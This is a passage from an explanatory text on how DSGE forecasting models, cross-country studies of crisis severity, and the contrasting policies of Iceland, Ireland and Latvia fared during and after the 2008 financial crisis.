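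Smets and Wouters began with a range of plausible values for each parameter, known as a prior. For any set of values, the Kalman filter forecasts the data one quarter ahead, compares the forecast with the outcome, and corrects its estimates of the unobserved variables before moving to the next quarter. The final parameter estimates balance the accuracy of these forecasts against the prior. For the share of firms that cannot reset their prices, the data moved the estimate from 0.5, the centre of the prior, to 0.66. For the response of working hours to wages, the data hardly changed the prior, so the estimate mostly reflects what Smets and Wouters believed beforehand.

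### Why the model forecasts a quick recovery

The model has one household, which owns all the capital, so nobody has a mortgage or can default. It has no banks and no credit spread, the extra interest that risky borrowers pay. Financial trouble such as a credit crunch can enter only through the risk-premium shock, which the model does not explain. Smets and Wouters noted that this shock has effects similar to a loss of firms' own funds in models that include lending.

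How long the damage lasts depends heavily on how persistent the shock is. Suppose a shock pushes output 6% below potential and, for simplicity, that the gap shrinks at the same rate as the shock.

| Persistence | At the start | After one quarter | After two | After four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −6% | −1.2% | −0.2% | −0.01% |
| 0.89 | −6% | −5.3% | −4.8% | −3.8% |
| 0.95 | −6% | −5.7% | −5.4% | −4.9% |

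With a persistence of 0.2, the gap almost disappears within a year, so output has to grow about six points faster than its trend. In the full model, habits and the cost of changing investment slow the return to trend, but the contrast between the rows remains.

The estimate of about 0.2 came from data that ended before the crisis. McDonald and Shalizi fitted the same model to data from 1956 to about 2006 and got 0.14. When economists at the New York Fed refitted it to data that included the crisis, they got 0.89 without adding a financial sector. The original model's forecasts were therefore optimistic in large part because disturbances of this kind had passed quickly in its sample.

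### Adding net worth, leverage and a credit spread

The usual way of adding lending comes from Ben Bernanke, Mark Gertler and Simon Gilchrist, who worked it out in the 1990s. Firms buy capital partly with their own money and partly with loans. Some of them will fail, and lenders can't cheaply find out which. Lenders therefore charge more than the safe interest rate, and they charge more still when a firm has little of its own money at stake. In the version that Cai, Del Negro and colleagues (2018), in *DSGE Forecasts of the Lost Recovery*, describe, the rule is roughly:

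change in credit spread = 0.052 × percentage change in leverage + change in the riskiness of firms

Leverage is the value of a firm's capital divided by its net worth, which is what it would have left after paying its debts. The spread is in percentage points per quarter.

Suppose a firm has capital worth 100 and debts of 60, so its net worth is 40 and its leverage is 2.5. If the price of capital falls by 10%, the capital is worth 90, the debt is still 60, and net worth drops to 30. Leverage rises by a fifth, to 3, and the credit spread rises by about one percentage point at a quarterly rate, or four points at an annual rate, compared with a normal annual spread of about two points.

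More expensive credit makes the firm invest less. When many firms invest less, the price of capital falls further, and net worth shrinks and the spread rises again. Firms rebuild their net worth mainly out of profits, which takes years, so a recession that began with financial trouble lasts much longer than in the model without a financial sector.

The New York Fed's economists also gave the model a new data series, the gap between interest rates on medium-grade corporate bonds and government bonds. Bond prices are available every day, while output figures are published weeks after the quarter ends.

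Lenders in this version still cannot run out of money or suffer a run. Lehman's collapse would again be a shock from outside the model, either to the risk premium or to the riskiness of firms. The model explains why financial damage spreads and lasts, but not how the crisis arose.

### The forecasts that the New York Fed made at the time

The New York Fed had used a small DSGE model for policy analysis since about 2004. It added financial frictions in 2010, and from June 2011 the model's forecasts went into a memo for the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. Cai and colleagues, most of whom worked on the model, compared its forecasts from March 2011 to March 2016 with what happened. They used the forecasts as originally made, so hindsight could not have improved them.

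| Compared with | Output growth | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Chip consensus (business economists) | About as accurate, up to two years ahead | No comparable forecasts |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | About as accurate | Somewhat worse |
| Fed policymakers | Slightly worse for the current year, much better two to four years ahead | Worse up to two years ahead, slightly better after that |

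The model's forecasts differed most from those of Fed policymakers in early 2011. The policymakers expected growth above 4%, because the economy had recovered quickly from earlier deep recessions. The model predicted a very slow recovery, which was much closer to what happened. Its inflation forecasts were less accurate. They missed the rise in 2011 and 2012 and were usually too low in later years.

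The model's forecasts benefited from inputs supplied by the bank's staff, who provided their own estimate of growth in the current quarter and the interest rates that financial markets expected, which took account of the zero lower bound. The comparison also rests on about twenty overlapping forecasts of a single recovery, only six of which extended four years ahead, so the policymakers' main mistake in 2011 is counted several times.

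### Reruns with and without frictions

To find out which part of the model accounted for its forecasting success, Cai and colleagues reran several versions for each quarter from April 2011 to April 2016, using the data available at each date. These reruns are weaker evidence than the published forecasts, because by then the researchers knew how the recovery had gone.

The forecasts from the version with financial frictions were about as accurate as the Blue Chip consensus. Those from the plain Smets–Wouters model were considerably worse, especially for output growth. The version with frictions also used data on long-run inflation expectations, so Cai and colleagues tried adding only those data to the plain model, but its growth forecasts stayed just as poor.

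In the version with financial frictions, almost all of the recession comes from financial shocks, and a risk-premium shock holds down growth for nearly twelve quarters. In the version without these frictions, much of the recession comes from shocks to investment and monetary policy, which fade quickly, so growth rebounds within a few quarters. When the rebound did not arrive, this version treated the shortfall as temporary and again forecast a rebound.

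The plain model also overstated the effect of the Fed's promise to keep interest rates low. Consumption in the model depends on interest rates far into the future, so several years of expected low rates led it to forecast a boom. Its growth forecasts improved when the economists left out the expected rates.

A model that forecast a slow recovery after every recession would have been right in 2011 for the wrong reason. To check whether the version with frictions did this, Cai and colleagues ran it on data from April 1982, at the bottom of an earlier deep recession. It correctly forecast a fast recovery, because it attributed that recession mostly to disturbances such as high interest rates. The check is useful, but the parameters were estimated on data up to 2016, long after the recovery being forecast.

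Cai and colleagues also report a comparison that makes the result less impressive. A formula that predicts growth from its own last two values did about as well as the model with frictions, and so did a forecast that growth would equal its past average. Adding the financial sector corrected the model's false forecast of a rebound, an error these simple methods never made.

They reply that nobody can analyse a policy with such a formula, and that forecasting is mainly a way to test a model. They add that good forecasts do not guarantee correct answers about policy, though bad ones suggest that something is wrong. By that standard, the plain model failed for 2011 to 2016 and the version with frictions passed, though the test was not very demanding. *Forecasts of the Lost Recovery* (2018), the New York Fed's summary for general readers on Liberty Street Economics, concedes that most or all pre-crisis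 DSGE models were "useless" for understanding many aspects of the crisis.

### Austria and Britain

The advantage of financial frictions is less clear outside the United States. Breuss (2018), in *Would DSGE Models Have Predicted the Great Recession in Austria?*, fitted eight DSGE models to Austrian data, once up to the first quarter of 2008 and once up to the third, when Lehman failed. The table shows the errors in forecasting output for four of these models and, for comparison, a commercial model of the older type. Errors are shares of the range over which output moved, so 0.3 means a typical error of 30% of that range.

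| Model | Error for 2008–2010, data to early 2008 | Error for 2008–2010, data to autumn 2008 | Error for 2008–2016, data to autumn 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smets–Wouters | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Smets–Wouters type with frictions | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Two-region model with cross-border bank lending | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| The European Central Bank's euro-area model | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Oxford Economics' global model (not DSGE) | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

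The plain model did slightly better than the version with financial frictions during the recession, and it predicted the turning point from data up to early 2008, which the version with frictions missed. Over the whole period to 2016, the version with frictions did slightly better. Austria had no housing crash, and the recession reached it mainly through trade and capital flows. Breuss also had to use the gap between Austrian and German government bond yields as the credit spread, which is a poor measure of what Austrian firms paid to borrow.

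Breuss is too generous in concluding that models with financial frictions or lending between banks could have forecast the recession. The model with cross-border lending did best, but nobody could have run it in 2008, because it was published in 2015 and built to include things that had contributed to the crisis. The forecasters at the Austrian Institute of Economic Research, who relied on judgment, did badly at first and then caught up. In December 2008 they expected output to fall by 0.5% in 2009, and by June 2009 they expected a fall of 3.4%. Output actually fell by 3.7%.

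The Bank of England adopted a DSGE model called BEQM in 2004 in place of an older model with estimated equations. Hendry and Muellbauer (2017) judge in *The future of macroeconomics* that BEQM clearly failed during and after the crisis, and that the Bank should have repaired the older model. In 2011 the Bank replaced BEQM with COMPASS, which belongs to the Smets–Wouters family.

Bank of England economists Nicholas Fawcett, Lena Körber, Riccardo Masolo and Matthew Waldron reported in 2015 on how COMPASS, the Bank's DSGE model, would have forecast before, during and after the crisis. Every kind of forecast they examined got much worse after the crisis began, and COMPASS's output forecasts deteriorated most. When they added survey data on forecasters' near-term growth expectations to the model, its output forecasts after the crisis could compete with the Bank's official ones, which drew on staff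 judgment.

Economists disagree about what this result means. *Why Central Bank Models Failed and How to Repair Them* (2016), an article on the finance blog Naked Capitalism, cites the study as evidence that sudden breaks in the economy invalidate DSGE models. But the success of the survey data suggests a smaller problem, that the model lacked up-to-date information. The two readings are compatible, since forecasters who read the news will notice a break long before it appears in quarterly statistics. Adding the survey data improved the forecasts but did not help the model explain the crisis.

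### The objection from location shifts

In VoxEU's *Why DSGEs crash during crises*, David Hendry, an Oxford econometrician, and Grayham Mizon argue that the trouble lies in the mathematics of these models. They distinguish ordinary bad luck from a *location shift*, a lasting, unforeseen change in the average. If growth has averaged 2.5% for decades, a forecast of 2.5% will be wrong most years, but the errors will cancel out. If the average then drops to 1.5% without anyone noticing, the same forecast will be one percentage point too high on average.

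A location shift also undermines the way modellers solve a DSGE model. Households in the model plan around what they will expect next quarter, and the solution relies on the law of iterated expectations, which says that today's best guess of tomorrow's expectation is today's expectation. Hendry and Mizon use a coin to show how this law can fail. A gambler who will win €1 for every head in 100 tosses of a fair coin expects €50, and has no reason to think this estimate will change by tomorrow. If someone then swaps in a coin that comes up heads 60% of the time, the right estimate tomorrow is €60. Today's estimate was €10 too low because of the swap, rather than chance in the tosses.

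They support the argument with data on British unemployment since 1860, which falls into four periods with very different averages. They also use artificial data to show that quite different changes inside an economy can produce nearly the same V-shaped slump. People living through such a slump would not know what had changed until long afterwards, so it is unrealistic to assume that they quickly form the right expectations.

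*Reply to Hendry and Mizon*, from the newsletter longandvariable, objects that their criticism applies to DSGE models with fixed parameters and variances, and that economists have built others in which these change over time. This answers the criticism well for kinds of change that the modeller has thought of, but less well for changes that nobody anticipated. However, Hendry and Mizon's point about biased forecasts applies to any method that assumes a stable past, including VARs and simple averages, so it can't by itself be a reason to prefer those methods to DSGE models.

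The American recovery fits their account fairly well. Output fell below its old path and did not catch up, and the forecasts that failed were those that assumed it would. The New York Fed's model accommodated this by representing the damage as a shock with a persistence of 0.95 or more. Such a shock is hard to tell from a permanent shift over two years, since one with a persistence of 0.98 is still at 85% of its initial size after eight quarters.

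According to the Oxford Martin School's summary, Hendry and Mizon's remedy is to embed the theory in a broader statistical model, so that the data can take precedence over it and the estimates can account for past shifts.

### Why DSGE models and VARs miss together

Wieland and Wolters had found that DSGE models and a VAR made errors of almost the same size in the recession. The British economist Michael Wickens has explained why this should be expected. Once an economist has linearised and solved a DSGE model, what remains is a set of equations that predict each variable from past values, much like a VAR with theoretical restrictions on its coefficients. The state-space form makes this visible. The best forecast of every future shock is zero, so, leaving out the constants, the forecast *h* quarters ahead is:

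forecast of *z*ₜ₊ₕ = *T*ʰ *z*ₜ

The forecast is made by applying the table *T* to the economy's current state once for each quarter. A VAR does the same with a *T* estimated from the data alone. If the two tables are similar and both models start from the same figures, their forecasts will be similar, and both will miss a large shock by about the same amount.

Economic theory can improve the forecast by giving a better *T*, and new data can improve it by giving a better estimate of the current state, but neither can predict the next shock. The credit spread helped the New York Fed's model in both ways, because it showed that financial conditions were bad, and the model's financial frictions implied that the effects would last.

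### The modellers' reply and what central banks use now

Lawrence Christiano, Martin Eichenbaum and Mathias Trabandt, the first two of whom had done much of the earlier work on which Smets and Wouters based their model, gave the fullest defence of DSGE models in *On DSGE Models* (2018). They accept that the models of 2007 lacked the mechanisms behind the crisis. They explain that modellers left out financial trouble because post-war recessions in America and western Europe had not seemed closely tied to it. In their view the whole profession, not just DSGE modellers, overlooked how vulnerable lightly regulated lenders had become to a run. Modellers have since added financial frictions, the zero lower bound and households with different incomes. *On DSGE Models* also argues that economists need models to experiment on because they can't experiment on real economies.

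Whelan makes a similar point about blame, noting that the big central banks had departments watching banks and financial markets, and that those departments missed the danger too.

The economist Noah Smith replied to a draft of the defence in *The cackling cartoon villain defense of DSGE* (2017), on his blog Noahpinion. He thought that the new models might well do better, but that their out-of-sample performance remained to be seen and the burden of proof lay with their makers. Whether a model deserves credit for a part added after the failure is a wider question that also comes up with economic policies. The modellers' best evidence of performance is the New York Fed's published forecasts, though simple formulas predicted growth about as well.

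Central banks still use DSGE models but don't rely on them alone. In 2025 the New York Fed was still publishing regular forecasts from its DSGE model, and the Federal Reserve Board still maintained FRB/US, its large estimated model. The European Central Bank uses both a DSGE model, which now includes financial frictions, and ECB-BASE, a large estimated model. The most public rethink was in Britain, where Bernanke, by then retired from the Fed, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting in 2024 and recommended that it replace COMPASS or at least thoroughly revamp it.

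## The search for what marked out the hardest-hit countries

The models in the previous section each describe one economy, or at most a few, so they do little to explain why the same world recession did far more damage in Latvia than in Poland. In the spring of 2009 two economists in California, Andrew Rose and Mark Spiegel, studied that question using a lot of data and very little theory. They assumed that a correct account of the crisis should at least explain which countries it hit hardest, even if it could not explain when the crisis struck. If soaring house prices were the fundamental cause, for example, countries where house prices had soared should generally have done worse than others.

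In April 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, called on the IMF to help give early warning of future crises. A warning system has to identify both which countries are in danger and when a crisis will come. Rose and Spiegel (2009), in *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, tried to identify only the countries. They expected this to be easier, especially as they already knew that a crisis had happened.

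### Severity as a hidden quantity

Their sample was the 107 countries and territories with an income per head of at least $10,000 in 2003, or with at least $4,000 and a population of at least a million. They collected candidate causes from the theories then in circulation, including credit growth, house and share prices, bank regulation, government debt, the quality of institutions and latitude. By their later count, they tried more than a hundred. All the figures dated from 2006 or earlier, because later ones might leave governments too little time to act and would partly reflect governments' responses to the crisis.

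Severity was harder to measure, since no statistic records it directly. Rose and Spiegel treated it as an unseen quantity with four visible symptoms: growth in output, share prices, the exchange rate and the country's credit rating among international lenders. Their model has two equations:

*y*ᵢⱼ = *β*ⱼ *ξ*ᵢ + *ν*ᵢⱼ

*ξ*ᵢ = *γ*₁*x*ᵢ₁ + *γ*₂*x*ᵢ₂ + … + *ζ*ᵢ

- *y*ᵢⱼ is symptom *j* in country *i*, such as the change in Iceland's share prices.
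- *ξ*ᵢ is the unseen state of country *i*, and a lower value means a worse crisis.
- *β*ⱼ is how strongly that state affects symptom *j*.
- *x*ᵢ₁, *x*ᵢ₂ and so on are the candidate causes, and each *γ* is the strength of one cause.
- *ν*ᵢⱼ and *ζ*ᵢ are errors, for everything the equations leave out.

The model treats each symptom as an imperfect measure of how badly the crisis hit a country, and treats that severity as dependent on conditions there beforehand. Rose and Spiegel set the scale by fixing *β* at one for share prices. If *β* for output growth were 0.1, a cause that took 20 points off share prices would also have to take two points off growth. A candidate cause therefore gains little support from matching one symptom by luck.

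The model's ranking was sensible on the whole, with Iceland the hardest hit and Estonia, Latvia, Ukraine, Ireland and Britain also near the top. Japan looked almost unharmed because the yen had risen, although its output had plunged.

Only two of the candidate causes were reliably linked to how badly countries suffered. Richer countries suffered more, as did countries whose share prices had risen steeply between 2003 and 2006. House-price growth and the quality of bank regulation showed no reliable link. The share-price result is less informative than it looks, because falling share prices are one of the four symptoms used to measure severity, and the markets that rose fastest may simply have had furthest to fall.

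### The 2010 update

Within a year, other economists had reported more success. In *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the Crisis*, Rose and Spiegel (2010) took nine causes that other studies had supported and tested each against seven measures of severity in six groups of countries, or 42 tests per cause.

Fixed exchange rates and the size of bank lending relative to output showed little effect. Countries suffered less if bank credit had grown slowly, if regulation of credit was strict, or if they had a current-account surplus, meaning that they earned more abroad than they spent there and had no shortfall to cover by borrowing. Rising house prices and short-term foreign debt seemed to do harm too, but Rose and Spiegel had data on house prices for only 45 countries and on short-term debt for only 52.

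Most of these effects weakened when Rose and Spiegel put the three causes into one equation with income per head, the earlier rise in share prices and trade with the United States. Regulation had a statistically significant effect on six of the seven measures of severity, the current account on two, credit growth on one and the rise in share prices on none. Output growth over 2008 and 2009 was among the easiest measures to explain, and the six causes together accounted for 41% of its variation.

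The regulation score comes from an index of economic freedom, where a higher number means lighter regulation, although a note under one of the paper's tables describes it the other way round. A country one point higher on the index grew about two percentage points less over the two years. Among high-income countries alone, the effect was practically zero. Rose and Spiegel then tried the same variable, their best predictor for 2008, on the world slowdowns of 1991 and 2001. Lighter regulation was not associated with significantly slower growth in either, and in several groups of countries it went with faster growth.

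### Two studies that found more

Lane and Milesi-Ferretti (2010), in *The Cross-Country Incidence of the Global Crisis*, were more optimistic. They tried to explain average growth in 2008 and 2009 in up to 162 countries from conditions before the crisis, and concluded that level of development, credit growth, current-account deficits and openness to trade all helped explain it. The table gives examples based on their full-sample estimates.

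| Difference between two otherwise similar countries | Slower growth in 2008–09, points a year |
|---|---|
| Twice the income per head | 0.9 |
| Credit grew by an extra 10% of GDP from 2004 to 2007 | 0.3 |
| Current-account deficit larger by 10% of GDP | 0.6 |
| Imports plus exports larger by 50% of GDP | 0.4 (not significant) |

Trade openness is the weakest of the four factors, since it was significant at even the 10% level in only one of the five samples. The other effects are real but modest. The estimates imply that a country with a current-account deficit of 20% of GDP, where credit had grown by 40% of GDP, would grow about 2.3 percentage points a year more slowly than a similar country with balanced accounts and no credit boom. By comparison, Latvia's output shrank by 11.5% a year.

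Frankel and Saravelos (2011), in *Can Leading Indicators Assess Country Vulnerability?*, first reviewed 83 studies of earlier crises, written before the 2008 crisis or in its first months, and counted how often each indicator was significant. Two indicators were significant much more often than the rest. A country's reserves, the foreign currency its central bank holds, were significant in 50 studies, and the real exchange rate, which measures how expensive a country has become compared with its trading partners, was significant in 48. Frankel and Saravelos then tested about 50 indicators on the crisis of 2008 and 2009, in more than 300 regressions.

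Reserves were again the best predictor of how hard a country was hit. Countries with large reserves before the crisis generally suffered less, and the pattern was particularly clear when Frankel and Saravelos measured reserves against foreign debt. In countries whose real exchange rate had risen, the currency fell further, but output did not shrink noticeably more.

These links are also weak. Reserves equal to a year's GDP were associated with a difference in one measure of currency pressure about half as large as the gap between Russia and China. A simple equation for 151 countries that included reserves but not exchange rates explained 4% of the variation. Frankel and Saravelos also tried to predict which countries would need an IMF loan. Using a probability of one third as the threshold for a warning, they correctly flagged about three in ten of the countries that borrowed and wrongly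 flagged two in ten of the rest. If 20 countries out of 100 needed loans, that would mean six correct warnings and 16 false ones.

### Why they disagree

| Study | Period | Severity | Countries | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rose and Spiegel, 2009 | 2008 | Four symptoms combined | 107 | Income, earlier rise in share prices |
| Rose and Spiegel, 2010 | 2008 and 2009 | Seven measures | Up to 107 | Regulation; more weakly, current account and credit growth |
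| Lane and Milesi-Ferretti | 2008 and 2009 | Output and spending | Up to 162 | Income, credit growth, current account |
| Frankel and Saravelos | Autumn 2008 to spring 2009 for markets, mid-2008 to mid-2009 for output | Five separate measures | 58 to 156 | Reserves; real exchange rate for currencies |

Frankel and Saravelos attributed the difference mainly to the time window. They measured currencies and share prices from the day Lehman Brothers failed to the low point of world share prices in March 2009. Many economies had kept growing well into 2008, so figures for the calendar year combine that growth with the crash. An economy that grows at an annual rate of 4% for eight months and then shrinks at a rate of 8% for four ends the year where it started, just like one that did not grow at all. They reported on VoxEU that many of their indicators, including reserves, lost significance when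 they reran their tests on the calendar year 2008.

Their window describes the crisis better, and they based it on events in the markets. But anyone using reserves as an early warning would need to know that the indicator works for some six-month periods and not for the year that contains most of them. The window also can't be the whole explanation, because Rose and Spiegel included 2009 in their update and still found no consistent effect of reserves after measuring them in several ways.

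Whether a country appears to have suffered at all can depend on the measure. In Lane and Milesi-Ferretti's data, Russia, eight other former Soviet republics and Mongolia grew by an average of 3.6% a year in 2008 and 2009, while output in the industrial countries shrank. Compared with 2005 to 2007, however, growth fell by 7.3 percentage points in the first group and 4.6 points in the industrial countries. Depreciation is also a misleading measure, because Poland let its currency float while Estonia tied its own to the euro. Poland therefore looks worse hit than Estonia by depreciation, but much better off by almost every other measure.

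The results also depend on which countries are in the sample. Lane and Milesi-Ferretti's estimate for credit growth more than doubled when they left out the poorest countries and the small financial centres.

The results of Rose and Spiegel's update and Lane and Milesi-Ferretti's study are more similar than their conclusions. They cover the same two years, and both find that output growth was worse in rich countries and those with current-account deficits. Rose and Spiegel account for 41% of the variation in output growth, and Lane and Milesi-Ferretti for 44%. They mostly disagree about what counts as a successful explanation. Lane and Milesi-Ferretti think output is what needs explaining, while Rose and Spiegel want a cause to hold for every reasonable measure and group of countries. That standard is harsh for explaining one recession but fair for a warning system, because its users won't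 know in advance which measure will matter.

### A hundred variables and a hundred countries

A candidate passes a 5% test if a link as strong as the one in the data would turn up less than 5% of the time when there is really no link. Suppose a researcher tests 100 causes and all of them are irrelevant:

expected number that pass = 100 × 0.05 = 5

chance that at least one passes = 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

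This assumes that the tests are independent, but the danger remains when they are not. The researcher will almost certainly find something that looks like a cause, and can easily think of a plausible story for it. Putting all the causes into one equation doesn't solve the problem, because with 107 countries, 100 irrelevant variables would on average "explain" about 94% of the differences (100 ÷ 106).

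To guard against chance findings, Frankel and Saravelos took their main candidates from earlier research. They counted an indicator as useful if it was significant at the looser 10% level for at least two of their five measures, always in the same direction. If the measures were unrelated, an irrelevant indicator would pass about 4% of the time, or two times in fifty. About twenty indicators passed in their simplest tests. That is too many to attribute to luck, but the measures are correlated with one another, as are many of the indicators, so the twenty represent far fewer than twenty separate findings.

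A small sample can also hide real causes. If the true correlation between a cause and the severity of the crisis were 0.2, a 5% test on 107 countries would miss it nearly half the time. Rose and Spiegel's failure is therefore decent evidence that no single cause explains most of the pattern, but weak evidence against any cause with a modest effect. It doesn't contradict the finding that credit booms raise the risk of a crisis, because that finding came from comparing many crises and Rose and Spiegel studied only one.

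### When a crisis spreads

Rose and Spiegel suggested three possible reasons for their failure. The crisis might have had different causes in different countries, although they thought this unlikely because so many countries got into trouble at once. A worldwide shock might have hit countries in a pattern unrelated to anything they had measured. Or the crisis might have begun in one country, probably the United States, and spread to others.

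If the crisis spread from country to country, their premise is too strong. If reckless mortgage lending in America caused the whole crisis, other countries would have suffered according to their ties with America, or with countries that had such ties, and their own house prices might have mattered very little. House prices fell before the crisis in Germany and Japan, and both countries had deep recessions. This is strong evidence against the idea that each country's recession came from its own housing bubble, but it is no evidence against an American origin. Frankel and Saravelos avoided the problem by stating that they were studying "the victims of contagion, not the originators".

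In a companion paper from the same year, Rose and Spiegel (2009) tested for contagion directly, using 85 countries. They found no sign of it, and countries that held more American assets or sold more to Americans did slightly better, if anything. Contagion should have hurt Canada more than Britain, for example, because Canada held just over half of its foreign portfolio investments in the United States and Britain about a quarter.

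This result is surprising but not conclusive. Lane and Milesi-Ferretti point out that the data on mortgage securities record where the holder is based, which may not be where the losses fall. The largest foreign holder, for example, was the Cayman Islands. They also note that output fell less in the United States than in the worst-hit countries, which may be why exporting to the United States did not hurt other countries much.

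Their own evidence points to a broader route, through trade with all partners. They took the part of each country's growth that pre-crisis conditions could not explain and compared it with the change in its trading partners' growth. For every extra percentage point by which the partners' growth had dropped, the country's own growth was 0.8 to 0.9 points lower, which accounted for 10% to 15% of the unexplained differences. Not all of this is necessarily trade, because partners can also slump together when the same foreign banks stop lending to all of them. The measure also could not have served as a warning in 2006, because it depends on how the partners fared during the crisis.

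## Iceland, Ireland and Latvia

Comparisons of a hundred countries leave out most of what each government did once the crisis had begun. Iceland, Ireland and Latvia allow a closer look at those decisions. All three are small open economies whose banks had borrowed abroad to finance a property boom, and all three needed loans from the IMF and European governments, but their governments handled the currency, the banks and the budget differently. Darvas (2011), in *A Tale of Three Countries*, a paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, called the comparison "a kind of controlled experiment", though he warned that he could not always isolate the effect of each policy.

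| | Iceland | Ireland | Latvia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.3 million | 4.4 million | 2.3 million |
| Credit to households and firms, 2000 and 2007 | 97% and 349% of GDP | 105% and 200% | 19% and 89% |
| Current-account deficit before the crisis | Over 20% of GDP | About 5% | Over 20% |
| Currency | Fell by about half | Kept the euro | Kept its peg to the euro |
| Who bore most of the banks' losses | Foreign creditors | Irish taxpayers | Nordic parent banks |
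| Controls on moving money abroad | Yes | No | No |
| Spending cuts and tax rises in 2009 | 5.1% of GDP | 5.0% | 9.4% |
| Spending cuts and tax rises, 2009 to 2011 | 14.0% of GDP | 11.3% | 14.9% |

Iceland had the least choice about its banks. Benediktsdóttir, Eggertsson and Þórarinsson (2017), in *The Rise, Fall, and Resurrection of Iceland*, trace how the assets of the three largest grew from about one year's GDP in 1998 to nine times GDP in 2008, when all three failed within a week. The government could not have covered losses on that scale. It moved domestic deposits and loans into new banks, gave depositors first claim on the assets, and left the rest to the old banks' creditors, so commentators are wrong when they say, as they often do, that Iceland simply let its banks go bust. Ordinary bondholders recovered about 29% of their money.

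In September 2008 the Irish government guaranteed about €440 billion of the €575 billion that Irish-owned banks owed. It later wanted bondholders to share the losses, but European institutions, above all the European Central Bank, blocked this because they feared for bank funding across the euro area. Supporting the banks added about 40% of GDP to Ireland's public debt, compared with 20% in Iceland and 7% in Latvia.

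Latvia's bill was small because Swedish and other Nordic banks owned about 60% of its banking system. They covered their subsidiaries' losses and mostly kept funding them. Many economists urged Latvia to devalue, and the IMF had doubts about the peg, as Blanchard, Griffiths and Gruss (2013) recount in *Boom, Bust, Recovery*. The government refused because it expected devaluation to bankrupt people with euro debts and delay Latvia's adoption of the euro, which took place in 2014.

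### What a standard open-economy model predicts

When foreign lenders stop lending, a country can no longer spend more abroad than it earns there. It can close the gap by becoming poorer and importing less, or by making its own goods cheaper than foreign ones, so that it exports more and people at home buy fewer imports. The cheaper-goods route costs fewer jobs. It depends on this ratio:

relative labour cost = exchange rate × (hourly wage ÷ output per hour) ÷ foreign labour cost per unit

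Suppose a worker earns €10 an hour and makes two units in that time, so each unit costs €5 in labour. That cost can fall to €4 if the currency loses 20% of its value, the wage falls to €8, or the worker makes 2.5 units an hour.

The model predicts that a devaluation will quickly lower relative costs and raise exports early on. Workers lose because imported goods cost more, but nobody has to negotiate a pay cut. The danger is that debt in foreign currency immediately grows when measured in domestic currency.

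If the exchange rate is fixed and wages do not fall, the model predicts that imports shrink because people have less to spend, and that unemployment stays high.

An internal devaluation is an attempt to get the benefits of a devaluation while keeping the exchange rate fixed. High unemployment pushes wages down, firms cut their prices, and exports recover. Economists expected this to be slow because workers resist pay cuts.

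The changes in wages, costs, output and employment in the table come from Darvas. The changes in wages and costs are measured from just before each country's slump to the third quarter of 2011.

| | Iceland | Ireland | Latvia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output, 2007 to 2010 | −9% | −10% | −21% |
| Employment, 2007 to 2010 | −5% | −13% | −17% |
| Unemployment before the slump and at its worst | About 2% and 8% | About 5% and 15% | 6% and 21% |
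| Exchange rate against trading partners | −45% | −2% | −1% |
| Hourly wages | +24% | 0% | −10% |
| Hourly wages after inflation | −9% | +2% | −16% |
| Output per hour | +3% | +12% | +6% |
| Relative labour cost | −31% | −13% | −19% |
| Output per head back at its peak | 2016 | 2015 | 2015 |
| Growth in output in 2025 | 1.3% | 8.0% | 2.1% |
| Latest unemployment | 7.6% (early 2026) | About 5% (2025) | 6.9% (2025) |

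The recovery dates for Iceland and Ireland are based on Benediktsdóttir and colleagues, and Latvia's is based on the World Bank's figures for output per head. The 2025 growth rates come from FRED's *National Accounts* series for Iceland, the Central Statistics Office's *Annual National Accounts Results for Year 2025* for Ireland, and the Central Statistical Bureau's *In 2025, GDP has increased by 2.1 %* (2026) for Latvia. The latest unemployment rates come from the Iceland Chamber of Commerce and Latvia's Ministry of Economics.

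### Checking the predictions

Iceland's devaluation had most of the effects the model predicts. Iceland's relative costs fell by nearly a third, and it was the only one of 34 countries whose exports grew in 2009. It kept nearly all its industrial jobs, while Ireland and Latvia each lost almost a fifth of theirs. The higher inflation that came with the devaluation also kept Iceland's central bank from reaching the zero lower bound. Exports of services, which picked up a year after the króna fell, are better evidence of the devaluation's effect than total exports, because about half of Iceland's exports were fish and aluminium, and aluminium exports rose mainly through capacity that companies had added before the crisis.

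The predicted debt problems also occurred. More than 70% of corporate loans were in foreign currency, and bad loans rose to over 40% of the original value of all lending. But the new banks had taken over their loans at less than half of face value, so they could afford to write them down. The Supreme Court then ruled that loans linked to foreign currencies were illegal, which a government considering devaluation could not have planned on. The ruling accounted for about 60% of the reduction in household debt.

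Darvas suspected that Iceland's good employment figures might partly reflect slowness in closing insolvent firms. Later data are evidence against this. Benediktsdóttir and colleagues found that defaults fell quickly after 2010, and that the share of firms' assets funded by equity rose from about 12% to over 40% by 2015.

In a comment published with the study of Latvia, the MIT economist Kristin Forbes reported research she did with Michael Klein on 85 countries between 2007 and 2011. Countries that let their currencies fall sharply grew more slowly at first than they were estimated to have grown otherwise, but significantly faster after six quarters. Growth fell almost at once in countries that raised interest rates sharply, as Latvia did to defend its peg.

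Ireland came closer to the prediction for a fixed exchange rate with rigid wages. Hourly wages did not fall between 2008 and 2011, and nearly all the improvement in relative costs came from higher output per hour. Darvas points out that this was hardly good news, since output per hour rose only because firms cut jobs faster than production.

Average wages can hide some pay cuts, though. Suppose a firm has five workers on €10 an hour and five on €20, an average of €15. If two of the low-paid workers lose their jobs, the average rises to €16.25. The firm could then cut everyone's pay by 5% and the average would still be above €15. Blanchard and colleagues estimated this effect for Latvia and found it small, about 3% from changes in workers' skills and less than 2% from shifts between industries.

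In Latvia the internal devaluation happened mostly in the public sector. Between 2008 and 2010 hourly labour costs fell by 26% in public administration but by only 2% in manufacturing. The public-sector cuts helped the budget but did not directly lower exporters' labour costs. The policy was meant to reduce private-sector wages, which hardly fell.

Latvian exports still recovered, rising by more than 40% between the autumn of 2009 and mid-2013, although the economies of Latvia's trading partners grew by only 11%. Blanchard and colleagues found that higher productivity had lowered labour costs, and that exporters kept their prices in line with foreign ones and took the savings as profit. They think the higher profits encouraged firms to export more. The wage share of national income fell from a peak of 58% to 46%.

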